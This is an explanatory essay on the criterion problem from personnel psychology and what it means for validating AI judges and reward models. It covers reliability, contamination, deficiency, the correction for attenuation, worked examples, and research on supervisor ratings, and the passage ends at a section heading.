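# The criterion problem in personnel psychology and the validation of AI judges

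## What is the criterion problem, and how does it reach AI judges?

The criterion problem is a long-standing difficulty in personnel psychology, the study of how organisations select, train and assess workers. Psychologists check a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with a later measure of their job performance, called the criterion. Job performance has many possible measures, which do not all agree, so someone has to choose among them. The choice is hard because researchers can check a test against a criterion but generally have nothing to check the criterion against, as Gottfredson pointed out in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (1991).

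The same difficulty arises with AI judges, which are models that score, rank or pass verdicts on the outputs of other models. Reward models are also judges in this sense, because they give outputs numerical scores that developers use to train other models or select among their outputs. AI judges do work that human raters used to do, and someone has to check whether they do it well.

Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers to a fixed set of difficult prompts. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the response they think is better. For 23 language models, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of .905 between the judge's ranking and the ranking from users' votes. (A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)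 The .905 correlation shows that the two rankings are similar. The judge may also be valid, but to conclude that from the correlation, a developer has to assume that users vote for the better model.

Researchers sometimes make that assumption openly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which proposes a way to remove a judge's bias from estimated win rates, treats Chatbot Arena votes as "ground truth" for a model's true win rate. This is a reasonable convention for correcting a judge towards the votes, but it leaves open how good a criterion the votes are.

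An AI judge's verdicts often can't be checked against the right answer, because nobody has it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, explain that evaluators usually collect several human ratings of each output and merge them into one "gold label". They object that for many outputs the rating instructions have more than one sound reading, so several different ratings are reasonable. For example, one careful rater may call a blunt reply rude while another calls it honest, and merging their ratings does not produce a right answer.

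When such labels are missing or doubtful, a developer can validate the judge against a downstream measure, meaning any later outcome, such as a vote, a sale, a program that passes its tests, or the quality of a model trained on the judge's scores. The developer then has to show that the judge's scores predict that outcome. Personnel psychologists have validated hiring tests this way for about a century.

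### The terms

The hiring test is the predictor, and so is the AI judge. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the predictor $X$ and the criterion $Y$:

$$r_{XY}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{s_X\,s_Y}$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the standard deviations of the two measures. The US National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) gives an invented example with 400 workers, three levels of test score and four levels of job performance. Of the 100 workers with low test scores, 47 did unacceptable work. Of the 100 with high scores, only 2 did. (Two of the low scorers did superior work, so the test makes mistakes in both directions.) Number the levels from 1 upwards and the correlation comes out at .40, a size that the Council says would not be unusual in practice.

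This calculation does not depend on what the four levels of performance measure. If they were replaced by grades from a training course, with the same spread of numbers, the coefficient would still be .40. The Council therefore takes the view that the implications of such a study depend "first and foremost on the validity and acceptance of the criterion measure itself", and only secondarily on the strength of the correlation.

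Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that is repeatable rather than random error. The US military's Job Performance Measurement Project, which tried to build better criteria for its enlistment tests, had Marine riflemen carry out hands-on tasks. The National Research Council reports that test-retest reliability, or how closely scores from one occasion match scores from another, was .73 for land navigation and .20 for one of the squad automatic weapon tasks. On the usual reading, about four fifths of the variation in those weapon scores was random error.

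The other central idea is the ultimate criterion, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike defined in 1949 as the "complete final goal" that an organisation has in selecting or training people for a given kind of work. For a soldier, it is everything that counts as doing the job well throughout his service. For a customer-support model, it is everything its deployment is supposed to achieve, including effects that show up months later or that no one logs. Nobody ever measures an ultimate criterion in full, but the term is a useful reminder of what the available measures stand in for.

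The actual criterion is the outcome that somebody did record and correlate with the predictor. The US armed services traditionally validated their aptitude tests against grades in basic and technical training, because the grades were credible, fairly reliable and available. An example with an AI judge comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They studied a Chinese matchmaking platform where parents look for partners for their adult children. A judge scored sales conversations on seven dimensions of quality, and the actual criterion was whether the parent then paid for the service. (The consultants in the main sample were human, though the platform also ran an AI one.)

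Criterion relevance is how far the actual criterion reflects the ultimate one. Training grades have some relevance to soldiering, since failures in training are expensive and a recruit who cannot learn the job cannot do it. But they are no substitute for measuring performance on the job. Gottfredson cites data that Ghiselli compiled in 1966, in which tests predicted training results and job performance to different degrees. Payment on the matchmaking platform is highly relevant if the goal is revenue, but less relevant if the goal is to serve parents well.

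Criterion deficiency occurs when a criterion leaves out part of what it should measure. Written examinations in military training, for example, don't test how well trainees handle equipment, which may be crucial to the job. Payment on the matchmaking platform doesn't measure whether the consultant was honest or whether anyone found a partner. Chen, Liu and colleagues gave safety a separate layer in their evaluation system, above both conversation quality and business results.

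Criterion contamination is systematic variation in the actual criterion that is unrelated to the ultimate criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes a supervisor who learns that an employee scored very well on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions on the job. The test score may influence the rating as much as the decisions do.

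Users' votes also have a contamination problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict human votes from the surface form of answers alone, ignoring their quality. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a public collection of votes on pairs of model answers. Contamination could therefore be substantial, but this figure doesn't measure it directly, because a better-organised answer is sometimes also the better answer. Users' expectations may matter too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave participants different framings of the models they used, and concluded that users' evaluations reflect expectations more than performance. When the researchers collected human scores to check their AI judge, they hid the model's identity, the framing and the judge's scores from the raters, which is the precaution the supervisor in SIOP's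 example needed.

In symbols (and with the simplification that the parts just add up), write the ultimate criterion as $U = R + D$ and the actual criterion as $Y = R + C + E$. Here $R$ is the part they share, $D$ is what the actual criterion leaves out, $C$ is contamination and $E$ is random error. The reliability of the actual criterion is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R+C)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

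and contamination sits in the numerator along with the relevant part. A criterion that measures the wrong thing consistently will therefore look very reliable. The case to worry about most, according to the National Research Council, is contamination that is correlated with the predictor, as when judge and users both have a weakness for long answers.

### How psychologists came to see the problem

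Personnel research began early in the twentieth century, when employers faced high accident rates and enormous staff turnover. Criterion measures, in Gottfredson's phrase, "leapt out at employers", and researchers concentrated on finding tests that would predict them.

Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, describe a national company that gave its salesmen a battery of tests at a series of sales conventions, planning to compare the scores with the auditor's records of commissions. The investigators learned only afterwards that commissions were not a fair measure of sales ability, because territories differed grossly and the company had no adequate basis for setting quotas. This is an example of contamination, since commissions depended partly on the territory. Ratings by branch managers and head-office executives did not agree with each other. The remaining measure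 was length of service, which the executives did not think was a good one either, and the investigators gave up.

Bingham and Freyd also noticed that the goal depends on who is asked. An employer wanted toolmakers who were good at making the particular tools he needed. Some groups of toolmakers took pride in moving from factory to factory, because it made them versatile. The employer's measure was tenure, so the most accomplished of them might have looked like failures. A company that sells matchmaking and a parent who buys it could disagree in the same way about what makes a conversation good.

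For the next two decades the tests improved faster than the criteria. By mid-century researchers had produced hundreds of validity studies, which, according to Gottfredson, made it clear that they had taken much more care over predictors than over the outcomes used to check them. Jenkins made this complaint in the title of a 1946 article, "Validity for What?", and later critics accused the field of using whichever measure was most available. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, observed that insisting on validation had become a trademark of professional psychologists, while "little attention and less effort" had gone into how to construct a criterion. Their classification of criterion faults includes deficiency, contamination and two scoring faults: unequal units along the scale, and wrong weights when several elements are added together.

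A US Army literature survey from about 1951, which the Army Research Institute later released, lists criteria available to the field, including units produced, accidents, absences, promotions, commissions, course grades, membership of professional societies and, as a "military criterion", whether the man was alive or dead. It also includes objections to many of them. Accidents often had causes beyond the worker's control, pay rises rarely followed merit, and written tests usually covered only part of the job.

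Psychologists argued about criteria for decades. In 1957 Wherry joked that they did not know what they were doing, "but we are doing it very carefully". In 1965 Wallace was still asking what criteria were supposed to be for. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviewed the literature since 1917 and described a shift away from "brute prediction", with more attention to concepts and calls to validate the criteria themselves. By then the Job Performance Measurement Project alone was evaluating at least 16 types of criterion. Supervisors' ratings, which Bingham and Freyd had called the least dependable criterion of all, were still widely used.

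### From workers to outputs and models

The vocabulary applies fairly directly to AI judges. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), for instance, describes teams that track satisfaction surveys, users' willingness to recommend the service and task success, all of which resemble measures that personnel departments use.

| Role | In hiring | In judging |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Hiring test | AI judge |
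| What receives the score | Worker | Whole model, or a single output |
| Ultimate criterion | Job performance in full | Usefulness in deployment in full |
| Actual criterion based on opinion | Supervisor's rating | User's vote or satisfaction survey |
| Actual criterion based on records | Sales, commissions | Purchases |
| Actual criterion based on a set task | Hands-on work test | Passing tests, task success |

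Hiring studies and studies of AI judges can differ in what receives the score. A hiring study calculates a correlation across workers, each of whom has one test score and one measure of performance. A study of a judge can calculate it across single outputs or across whole models. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) does both, comparing model rankings with the human reference on each question and also comparing one overall ranking averaged across the questions.

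The .905 for Arena-Hard is a correlation over 23 whole models, and averaging over many prompts makes a high correlation much easier to reach. A judge that sides with the better model's answer in only 55% of comparisons is hardly better than chance on any one prompt, but over 500 independent prompts it will put the two models in the right order about 99 times in 100. That is good enough for a developer who only wants to rank models, but one who wants to use the judge as a reward model should be much more worried, because the score of each output counts.

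*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) repeats a warning from research on search engines that a high correlation over whole systems can hide disagreement about individual documents. The prompted judges in that study agreed with the original relevance judgements at only .32 to .58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Other studies that test judges across individual outputs also report modest results. Across 60 matchmaking conversations, Chen, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of .272 between the judge's equally weighted overall score and payment. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's scores correlated with the consensus of three human raters at .575 for image generation, but at .171 for outreach and .156 for making up acronyms. The four judges in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026)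 predicted users' satisfaction no better than a constant guess.

Studies over models do not always give high figures either. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared judge-based rankings with Chatbot Arena's and found an average Kendall's tau of .48, which means that about 74% of pairs of models stood in the same order in both. (Tau usually comes out lower than Spearman's correlation on the same data, so .48 and .905 are not as far apart as they look.)

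Single outputs also differ from workers because a judge and a user often react to the same text, whereas an applicant takes the test on one day and does the job on others. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) describes a similar problem. When a language model predicts a depression score from the same interview that produced the score, the shared material inflates the agreement. The correlations were smaller when the language came from a separate source, though still large by the standards of psychology. A judge has to read the output it scores, so its validation cannot rely on separate text in the same way, and anything in the output that sways both judge and user for the wrong reasons will be mistaken for validity.

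### How far AI researchers have taken up the terms

The terms "criterion validity" and "predictive validity" are already in use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive criterion validity as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) defines criterion validity as correlation with "a known validated standard", which assumes that such a standard is available, and personnel psychologists could not find one. Researchers define these kinds of validity more often than they test them. Chen, Liu and colleagues write that the field has mostly validated its measures of dialogue quality against human judgement, and that to their knowledge nobody before them had tested multi-dimensional quality scores against purchases or other verifiable outcomes.

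Research on AI judges has hardly adopted personnel psychology's terms for faults in the criterion. The depression study is one of very few to apply "criterion contamination" to evaluations by language models, and there the model assesses people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) draws heavily on personnel psychology, but it is about AI that screens job applicants, which is the original problem with a new kind of test. No work on AI judges appears to use "criterion deficiency" or "ultimate criterion". The closest parallel to Thorndike's ultimate criterion is in *LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation scheme for people who use AI judges. It prompts them to work out what they are trying to evaluate, and what a perfect scenario would look like, before they choose evaluation criteria.

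## How can a flawed criterion make a good judge look bad, or a bad one good?

Random error in the criterion lowers every judge's validity coefficient by the same proportion, so with enough data it won't mislead a developer who only wants to know which of two judges is better. Contamination and deficiency can put the two judges in the wrong order, and more data will make that order look more certain.

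### Random error

Write the actual criterion as $Y = T + E$, where $T$ is everything repeatable in it (relevant or not) and $E$ is random error. Suppose $E$ has nothing to do with $T$ or with the judge's scores $X$. Then the error adds nothing to the covariance between judge and criterion, but it does add to the criterion's variance. If $r_{YY}$ is the criterion's reliability, then $s_T = s_Y\sqrt{r_{YY}}$, and so

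$$r_{XY}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,T)}{s_X\,s_Y}=r_{XT}\sqrt{r_{YY}}$$

The factor $\sqrt{r_{YY}}$ depends only on the criterion, so it is the same for every judge and doesn't change their ranking. For the Marine riflemen it would be .85 in land navigation (reliability .73) and .45 in the less reliable of the two squad automatic weapon tasks mentioned above (.20). Two aptitude tests that correlate .50 and .40 with the repeatable part of a task would correlate .43 and .34 with scores on the task if it were as reliable as land navigation, and .22 and .18 if it were as unreliable as the weapon task.

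Gottfredson concludes that, with adequate samples, an unreliable criterion leads an employer to choose the same battery of tests as a reliable one, provided both measure the same kind of performance. The tests get proportionately lower weights in the prediction equation, but the employer still selects the same applicants.

The sample has to be large enough, because the gap between the two tests fell from .09 to .04 while the sampling error did not fall with it. To detect a difference between two judges against a criterion with a reliability of .20, a developer needs roughly five times as many cases as against a perfectly reliable one. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that researchers can compensate for low reliability with more subjects, and that raising reliability beyond .80 has only a limited effect on results. A website with a steady stream of votes can often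 collect the extra cases, but an army that has to retest riflemen by hand may not be able to.

Gottfredson worries much more about noise when an organisation uses the measure directly. An organisation that promotes workers on an unreliable score rewards luck more often than it needs to. Likewise, a few thousand noisy votes may be enough to choose between two judges, but a developer who lets one user's vote decide which of two answers to keep will often keep the worse one.

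### The correction for attenuation

Equal shrinkage only holds within one criterion. Suppose one judge correlates .30 with a satisfaction survey whose reliability is .25, and another correlates .40 with a task score whose reliability is .80. The second judge looks better, but its criterion was also much less noisy. To compare them fairly, solve the equation above for $r_{XT}$:

$$r_{XT}=\frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{YY}}}$$

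This is the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. It gives .60 for the first judge and .45 for the second.

Spearman's full formula estimates how two traits would correlate if researchers could measure both without error. It divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$, where $r_{XX}$ is the predictor's reliability. A developer should normally leave out $r_{XX}$, because the judge will be just as noisy in use as it was in the study. Gottfredson likewise favors using the correlation between observed test scores and true criterion scores to assess how useful a test is.

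The correction can keep a team from rejecting a good evaluation. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) asks whether a team can release a change to an AI product because an automated evaluation improved, without running an A/B test (a randomised trial on live users). The relevant correlation is across past changes, between the improvement in the evaluation and the improvement in the A/B test, both of which are noisy. In Schultzberg's invented example of a customer-support agent, the reliabilities are .8 and .5 and the true squared correlation is .60. The team would observe a squared correlation of $.8 \times .5 \times .60 = .24$ and might well abandon an evaluation that was working.

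Schultzberg simulated the correction with 200 past changes, a true squared correlation of .50, and as much noise as signal in both measures. On average, the uncorrected estimate was too low by .37 and the corrected one was too high by .03. Individual corrected estimates still missed by about .17 (the root mean square error), because the correction removes most of the bias but adds scatter.

Corrected correlations scatter much more widely when samples are small. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated tasks that measure how well people suppress an automatic response, and set the true correlation at .80. The corrected correlations ranged from .38 to 1.72, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

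One problem is that the reliabilities used to correct a correlation are themselves estimates. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the usual interval around a corrected correlation can be too narrow because it is calculated as if the reliabilities were known. In one example, two five-item scales each have a reliability of .50, the observed correlation is .60, and every estimate comes from 100 people. The corrected correlation is 1.20. The usual interval runs from .95 to 1, but Moss's, which allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities, starts at .84.

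Moss adds that researchers often borrow a reliability estimate from another study, which may have been small. A developer who uses the reliability of votes from another website would be doing the same. An observed correlation of .30 becomes .42 after correction if the assumed reliability is .50, but .34 if it is .80, so psychologists' disagreement about the reliability of supervisors' ratings has practical consequences.

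Even a perfect correction recovers only the correlation with $T$, and $T$ includes any contamination and lacks whatever the criterion left out. Schultzberg's real data illustrate this. Upworthy, a US media site, tested different headlines for the same article on its visitors, and Schultzberg used 183 of these comparisons. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked. The reliabilities were high, at .93 and .74, but the corrected squared correlation was only .023, a correlation of about .15.

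So noise does not explain the weak result. Whether the judge was any good depends on what the headlines were for. It predicted clicks poorly, which is a failing if the site wanted clicks. But a headline can win clicks by holding back the point, so if the site wanted well-informed readers, clicks were a poor criterion and the .15 is hardly evidence against the judge.

### Contamination

Go back to the fuller breakdown of the criterion, $Y = R + C + E$, where $R$ is the relevant part and $C$ is contamination. The covariance with the judge is now

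$$\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)=\operatorname{cov}(X,R)+\operatorname{cov}(X,C)$$

If the judge does not respond to $C$, the last term is zero. Contamination then only adds to the variance of $Y$, so the coefficient shrinks as it does with random error, but the correction for attenuation won't restore it. If the judge rewards the same irrelevant features as the users, the last term is positive and the coefficient can rise. If the judge penalizes the features that users reward, the last term is negative and the judge looks even worse than one that ignores $C$.

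Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, worked out the sizes for laboratory measurements, where one mistake in preparing a sample can shift several readings at once. In the simplest case the relevant parts of the two measures have equal variance and correlate $\rho_0$, both measures contain the same shared error, and there is no other noise. If $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the shared error divided by the variance of the relevant part, the observed correlation is

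$$\rho=\frac{\rho_0\pm\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

with a plus if the error pushes both measures the same way and a minus if it pushes them in opposite ways. Set $\gamma^2 = 1$, so that a liking for long answers moves the scores as much as quality does. A judge with no ability to detect quality ($\rho_0 = 0$) will correlate .50 with the users. A judge that slightly prefers worse answers ($\rho_0 = -.30$) will correlate .35. And a decent judge ($\rho_0 = .50$) whose developers have taught it to mark down length, while the users still mark it up, will correlate −.25.

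Spearman's correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Saccenti and colleagues give a version for shared error, but to use it a researcher has to know how large that error is. Nobody knows this exactly for votes. The shared error is probably not negligible, because the surface-only models that Chen and colleagues tried on the MT-Bench votes also matched at least 55% of the labels in each of four other public collections. The risk of shared error is presumably greatest when the criterion comes from another AI judge.

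A pass/fail criterion has its own version of the problem. Schultzberg takes an AI judge that passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones, and uses it to compare an old and a new version of a product. If it is equally accurate on both, every difference between versions shrinks to .85 of its true size ($.90 + .95 - 1$), and the better version still comes out ahead. Now let the judge pass only 87% of the good outputs from the new version, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. If 65% of the new version's outputs are good and the true improvement is 2 percentage points, the measured improvement is

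$$.85\times 2-.03\times 65=-0.25$$

so a real gain shows up as a small loss. As Schultzberg points out, scoring more tasks would only make this wrong answer more precise. The algebra is the same for any pass/fail grader, so it also covers human experts and automatic tests when they supply the criterion.

Contamination can also enter when a researcher pools cases of different kinds. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product change in which the evaluation and the outcome are unrelated within each class. The squared correlation across both classes is still .81, because one class has higher averages on both measures. A judge's scores could correlate highly with sales in the same way if, for example, conversations about one product tended to score high and to end in a sale, for unrelated reasons.

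### Deficiency

A judge gets no credit for detecting what the criterion omits. If none of the candidate judges can detect the missing part, the omission doesn't change their ranking, though all of them may look more useful than they are. The omission can distort the ranking when one judge can detect the missing part and another can't. The National Research Council, following Brogden and Taylor's *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, regards such deficiency as most serious when the criterion leaves out aspects of performance that the predictor measures. It also cites the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who in 1971 was particularly concerned about faults that raise the apparent validity of one predictor and lower that of another.

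Grades in military training are biased towards written work over handling equipment, so they could easily make a vocabulary test look better than it should and a test of manual dexterity look worse.

The riflemen's results show how much a test's apparent validity can depend on what the criterion includes. The Council lists the correlation between each hands-on task and the General Technical score, an aptitude score that the Marine Corps used to place recruits in infantry jobs. The correlation was .51 for land navigation and .13 for firing a rifle with live ammunition. Correcting for the reliabilities of the two tasks (.73 and .45) gives .60 and .19, so random error does not explain the gap. An infantryman has to do both tasks, but the aptitude score would have looked excellent if the Marines had measured only navigation and nearly useless if they had measured only shooting.

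### Two judges

An invented example puts all this together. Suppose that answers from a model vary in three respects:

- $S$ is visible quality, such as whether the answer is clear and addresses the question.
- $H$ is hidden correctness, such as whether the code has a security flaw that users won't notice.
- $L$ is style, such as a confident tone and tidy formatting.

The three are independent and each has a variance of 1. The ultimate criterion is $U = 0.6S + 0.8H$. Users respond to what they see, so the actual criterion is

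$$Y = 0.6S + 0.6L + E$$

In the earlier notation, $0.6S$ is the relevant part, $0.8H$ is the deficiency and $0.6L$ is the contamination. There are two judges:

$$A = 0.6S + 0.6H + E_A \qquad B = 0.6S + 0.6L + E_B$$

Each error term has a variance of 0.28 and is independent of everything else. All four measures then have a variance of 1, so the correlation between any two is the sum of the products of their matching weights. Judge A shares only $S$ with the users, so their correlation is $.6 \times .6 = .36$. Judge B also shares $L$ with the users, which raises its correlation with them to $.36 + .36 = .72$. A's correlation with the ultimate criterion is $.36 + .48 = .84$, and B's is .36.

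So the developer would choose B, which is by far the worse judge. Correcting for attenuation widens B's misleading lead from .36 to .42. The reliability of $Y$ is .72, and dividing each correlation by its square root gives .42 for A and .85 for B.

The table starts from the ultimate criterion and brings in one fault at a time.

| Criterion | Reliability | A | B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
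| $0.6S + 0.8H$ (ultimate) | 1.00 | .84 | .36 | .84 | .36 |
| $0.6S + 0.8H + E$ (random error added) | .78 | .74 | .32 | .84 | .36 |
| $0.6S + E$ (hidden correctness left out) | .56 | .45 | .45 | .60 | .60 |
| $0.6S + 0.6L + E$ (style added) | .72 | .36 | .72 | .42 | .85 |

Random error lowers each judge's coefficient by 12%, and the correction restores it exactly. Leaving hidden correctness out of the criterion turns a large difference between the judges into a tie. It lowers A's coefficient, because A could detect hidden correctness, and raises B's, because B couldn't. Adding style to the criterion then puts B ahead. It also raises the criterion's reliability from .56 to .72, so a developer who compared the last two criteria on reliability alone would pick the one contaminated by style.

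A judge that responds only to style, with scores equal to $0.6L$ plus error with a variance of 0.64, would correlate .36 with the users, the same as A, the best judge in the example. But its correlation with the ultimate criterion would be zero, so the validity coefficient of .36 doesn't show which of the two judges is better.

The mistake has consequences if the developer uses the judge to choose outputs. Suppose the model writes ten answers, the judge picks the one it scores highest, and all the measures follow a normal distribution. The top score out of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected gain in any other measure is 1.54 times its correlation with the judge. Picking with A therefore raises real usefulness by 1.29 standard deviations, and picking with B raises it by .55. On the users' votes, however, A gains .55 and B gains 1.11, so anyone looking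 only at the votes would conclude that B was working twice as well. With 100,000 votes, the standard error of A's coefficient would be about .003, so sampling error would give little reason to doubt that conclusion.

The weights are made up, and the reversal depends on them. If hidden correctness has weight $h$ in the actual criterion and style has weight $l$, A's covariance with the criterion is $.36 + .6h$ and B's is $.36 + .6l$, so A comes out ahead whenever $h$ is larger than $l$. The ranking of these two judges therefore depends on whether users notice hidden mistakes more than they notice style.

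### What a correlation with the criterion guarantees

A developer who knows that the judge correlates highly with the criterion, and estimates that the criterion correlates highly with the ultimate one, still can't conclude that the judge is good. High correlation is not transitive, as Dubrovskiy (2022) notes in *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance*. $X$ can correlate with $Y$, and $Y$ with $U$, while $X$ and $U$ do not correlate at all.

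How far $X$ and $U$ can drift apart is easy to work out. Put every measure on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and write $a = r_{XY}$ and $b = r_{YU}$. Split the judge and the ultimate criterion each into a part that follows the actual criterion and a remainder:

$$X=aY+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,V\qquad U=bY+\sqrt{1-b^2}\,W$$

$V$ and $W$ are uncorrelated with $Y$ and also have variance 1. Multiplying the two equations and taking the average gives

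$$r_{XU}=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;r_{VW}$$

Since $r_{VW}$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the correlation between the judge and the ultimate criterion lies between

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* gives this proof and shows that no narrower limits are possible without further information. If both correlations are .8, the limits are $.64 \pm .36$, so the developer can be sure only of .28. (Dubrovskiy's result supplies a rule of thumb for high correlations: add up how far each falls short of 1, and double the total. The third correlation can't fall short by more than that. Here it gives a floor of .20, a little below the exact one.)

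The unknown $r_{VW}$ is the correlation between $V$, whatever the judge responds to beyond the criterion, and $W$, whatever matters beyond the criterion. It measures how far the judge is right when it disagrees with the users. In the example it is .82 for A and .16 for B. A's disagreements with the users are mostly right, but a validation study counts all of them as errors.

If $V$ and $W$ are unrelated, the correlation is $ab$, or .64 when $a$ and $b$ are both .8. The LessWrong post shows that this is also the average result if the three variables point in random directions. That makes $ab$ a fair guess for someone who knows nothing else, but a commenter on the post objects that people usually know something about what drives the correlations. For example, a developer who knows that the judge and the users both favor confident answers has a reason not to rely on $ab$.

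When can the developer at least be sure that the judge is better than nothing? Both correlations have to be positive, and so does the lower limit, which means

$$ab>\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Square both sides and multiply out, and the condition becomes

$$a^2b^2>1-a^2-b^2+a^2b^2\quad\text{or}\quad a^2+b^2>1$$

The two squared correlations must add up to more than 1, a condition that *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* also derives. A squared correlation is the share of the criterion's variance that another measure accounts for, so if the judge and the ultimate criterion each account for more than half of it, they must overlap. If the two correlations are equal, each must exceed .71.

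Few validity studies come close to this. The National Research Council's typical hiring test has a coefficient of .40, so its criterion would have to correlate above .92 with the ultimate one to guarantee that the test helps at all. The matchmaking judge correlates .272 with payment, so payment would have to correlate above .96 with the ultimate criterion. The judge in Arena-Hard does far better. It correlates .905 with users' votes, so the votes need to correlate only about .43 with the ideal ranking. Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so the same limits apply to it. If the votes correlate .70 with the ideal ranking, the judge's correlation with that ranking is at least .33. That guarantee covers only the ranking of whole models.

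Nobody has measured the ultimate criterion, so nobody can calculate $b$, and the limits are mainly useful for testing an assumption. They are also a worst case. Most hiring tests that fail the condition are probably still of some use, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from knowledge of the job and the criterion, not from the coefficient.

### A perfect score on a proxy

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) proves a related result for guardrails, which are filters that flag dangerous outputs from AI systems. The developer has checked the filter against a convenient proxy label but cares about some other behaviour. Xiao measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and .5 is chance. A filter with an AUC of 1 on the proxy can have any AUC from 0 to 1 on the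 behaviour.

The proof is short. Let the filter's scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the proxy label be positive whenever the score is above one half, so that the filter ranks the proxy perfectly. Now let the real behaviour match the proxy label with probability $p$, whatever the score, and be its opposite otherwise. A real positive then has a score in the upper half with probability $p$, and a real negative has one in the lower half with probability $p$. When both happen, the filter always ranks the pair correctly, which contributes $p^2$. When the two scores fall in the same half, which has a probability of $2p(1-p)$, the filter is right half the time. In the remaining cases it is wrong. The total is

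$$p^2+p(1-p)=p$$

and $p$ can take any value. (For an AUC of exactly 1, Xiao uses a different construction, so that the proxy and the behaviour still disagree on some cases.)

The limits on correlations give the same result. If a judge agrees perfectly with its criterion, $a = 1$, the square root vanishes and $r_{XU} = r_{YU}$. The judge is then exactly as good as the criterion and has the same faults, so trying to raise its validity coefficient further is useless.

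Xiao notes that a good result on a proxy is not guaranteed to carry over, but may well do so. It will if the filter's scores have nearly the same distribution among real positives as among proxy positives, and likewise among the negatives. The two AUCs differ by at most the sum of the two mismatches, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event). To estimate the difference between the AUCs, a researcher needs both labels for the same cases. If the proxy labels come from one set of outputs and the behaviour labels from another, the comparison also reflects every other difference between the two sets.

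## What did personnel psychologists find when they examined supervisor ratings?

Supervisors' ratings are by far the most common criterion for validating hiring tests, and psychologists have complained about them for more than a century. A university can validate an admissions test against students' grades, but most employers have no record of performance that is nearly as good. Employers rely on ratings because almost every worker has a supervisor, who can fill in a form without disrupting much work. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) groups ratings with attendance records and training grades as "measures of convenience", none of them a very convincing indicator of how well someone does the job.

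### One impression, several scores

A rating form usually has separate scales for qualities such as leadership, teamwork and technical skill. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike (father of the Robert Thorndike who defined the ultimate criterion) concluded that raters could not judge such qualities independently, because their general impression of a person influenced their ratings on every scale. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

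In *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* (Lance, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008), a supervisor, a peer and a subordinate rated each of 520 managers, who also rated themselves. They scored how well the manager met job responsibilities, respected themselves and others, and led people. When one person scored two different qualities, the scores correlated .81 on average. When two people scored the same manager, their scores correlated .18 on average for the same quality and .13 for different qualities, so it made little difference whether they were rating the same thing.

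Supervisors' ratings on their own show a similar pattern. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues traced more than 49% of the variation in ratings in two samples to effects involving the rater. The separate qualities on the rating form accounted for between 1% and 11%.

An employer who needs only an overall score could accept halo if the general impression were accurate. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, examined what else might influence that impression. Ratings depended heavily on how much the supervisor liked the employee, even after the researchers allowed for the employee's ability. After one month, ratings also reflected how qualified the supervisor had expected the newcomer to be. That effect had disappeared by the fifth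 month, but by then supervisors were giving higher ratings to employees of their own ethnic group. The researchers found no sign of sex bias.

The test's apparent validity fell substantially when Lefkowitz and Battista controlled for these influences, so part of its success came from predicting whom supervisors would like or expect to do well. The finding about expectations also suggests that SIOP's example, in which a supervisor had seen an employee's test score, is an extreme case, since a general idea of someone's qualifications may be enough to affect the rating. But the lower validity figure may be too low. Supervisors may like people partly because they work well, and in that case controlling for liking removes some real performance along with the bias.

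### The military builds a benchmark

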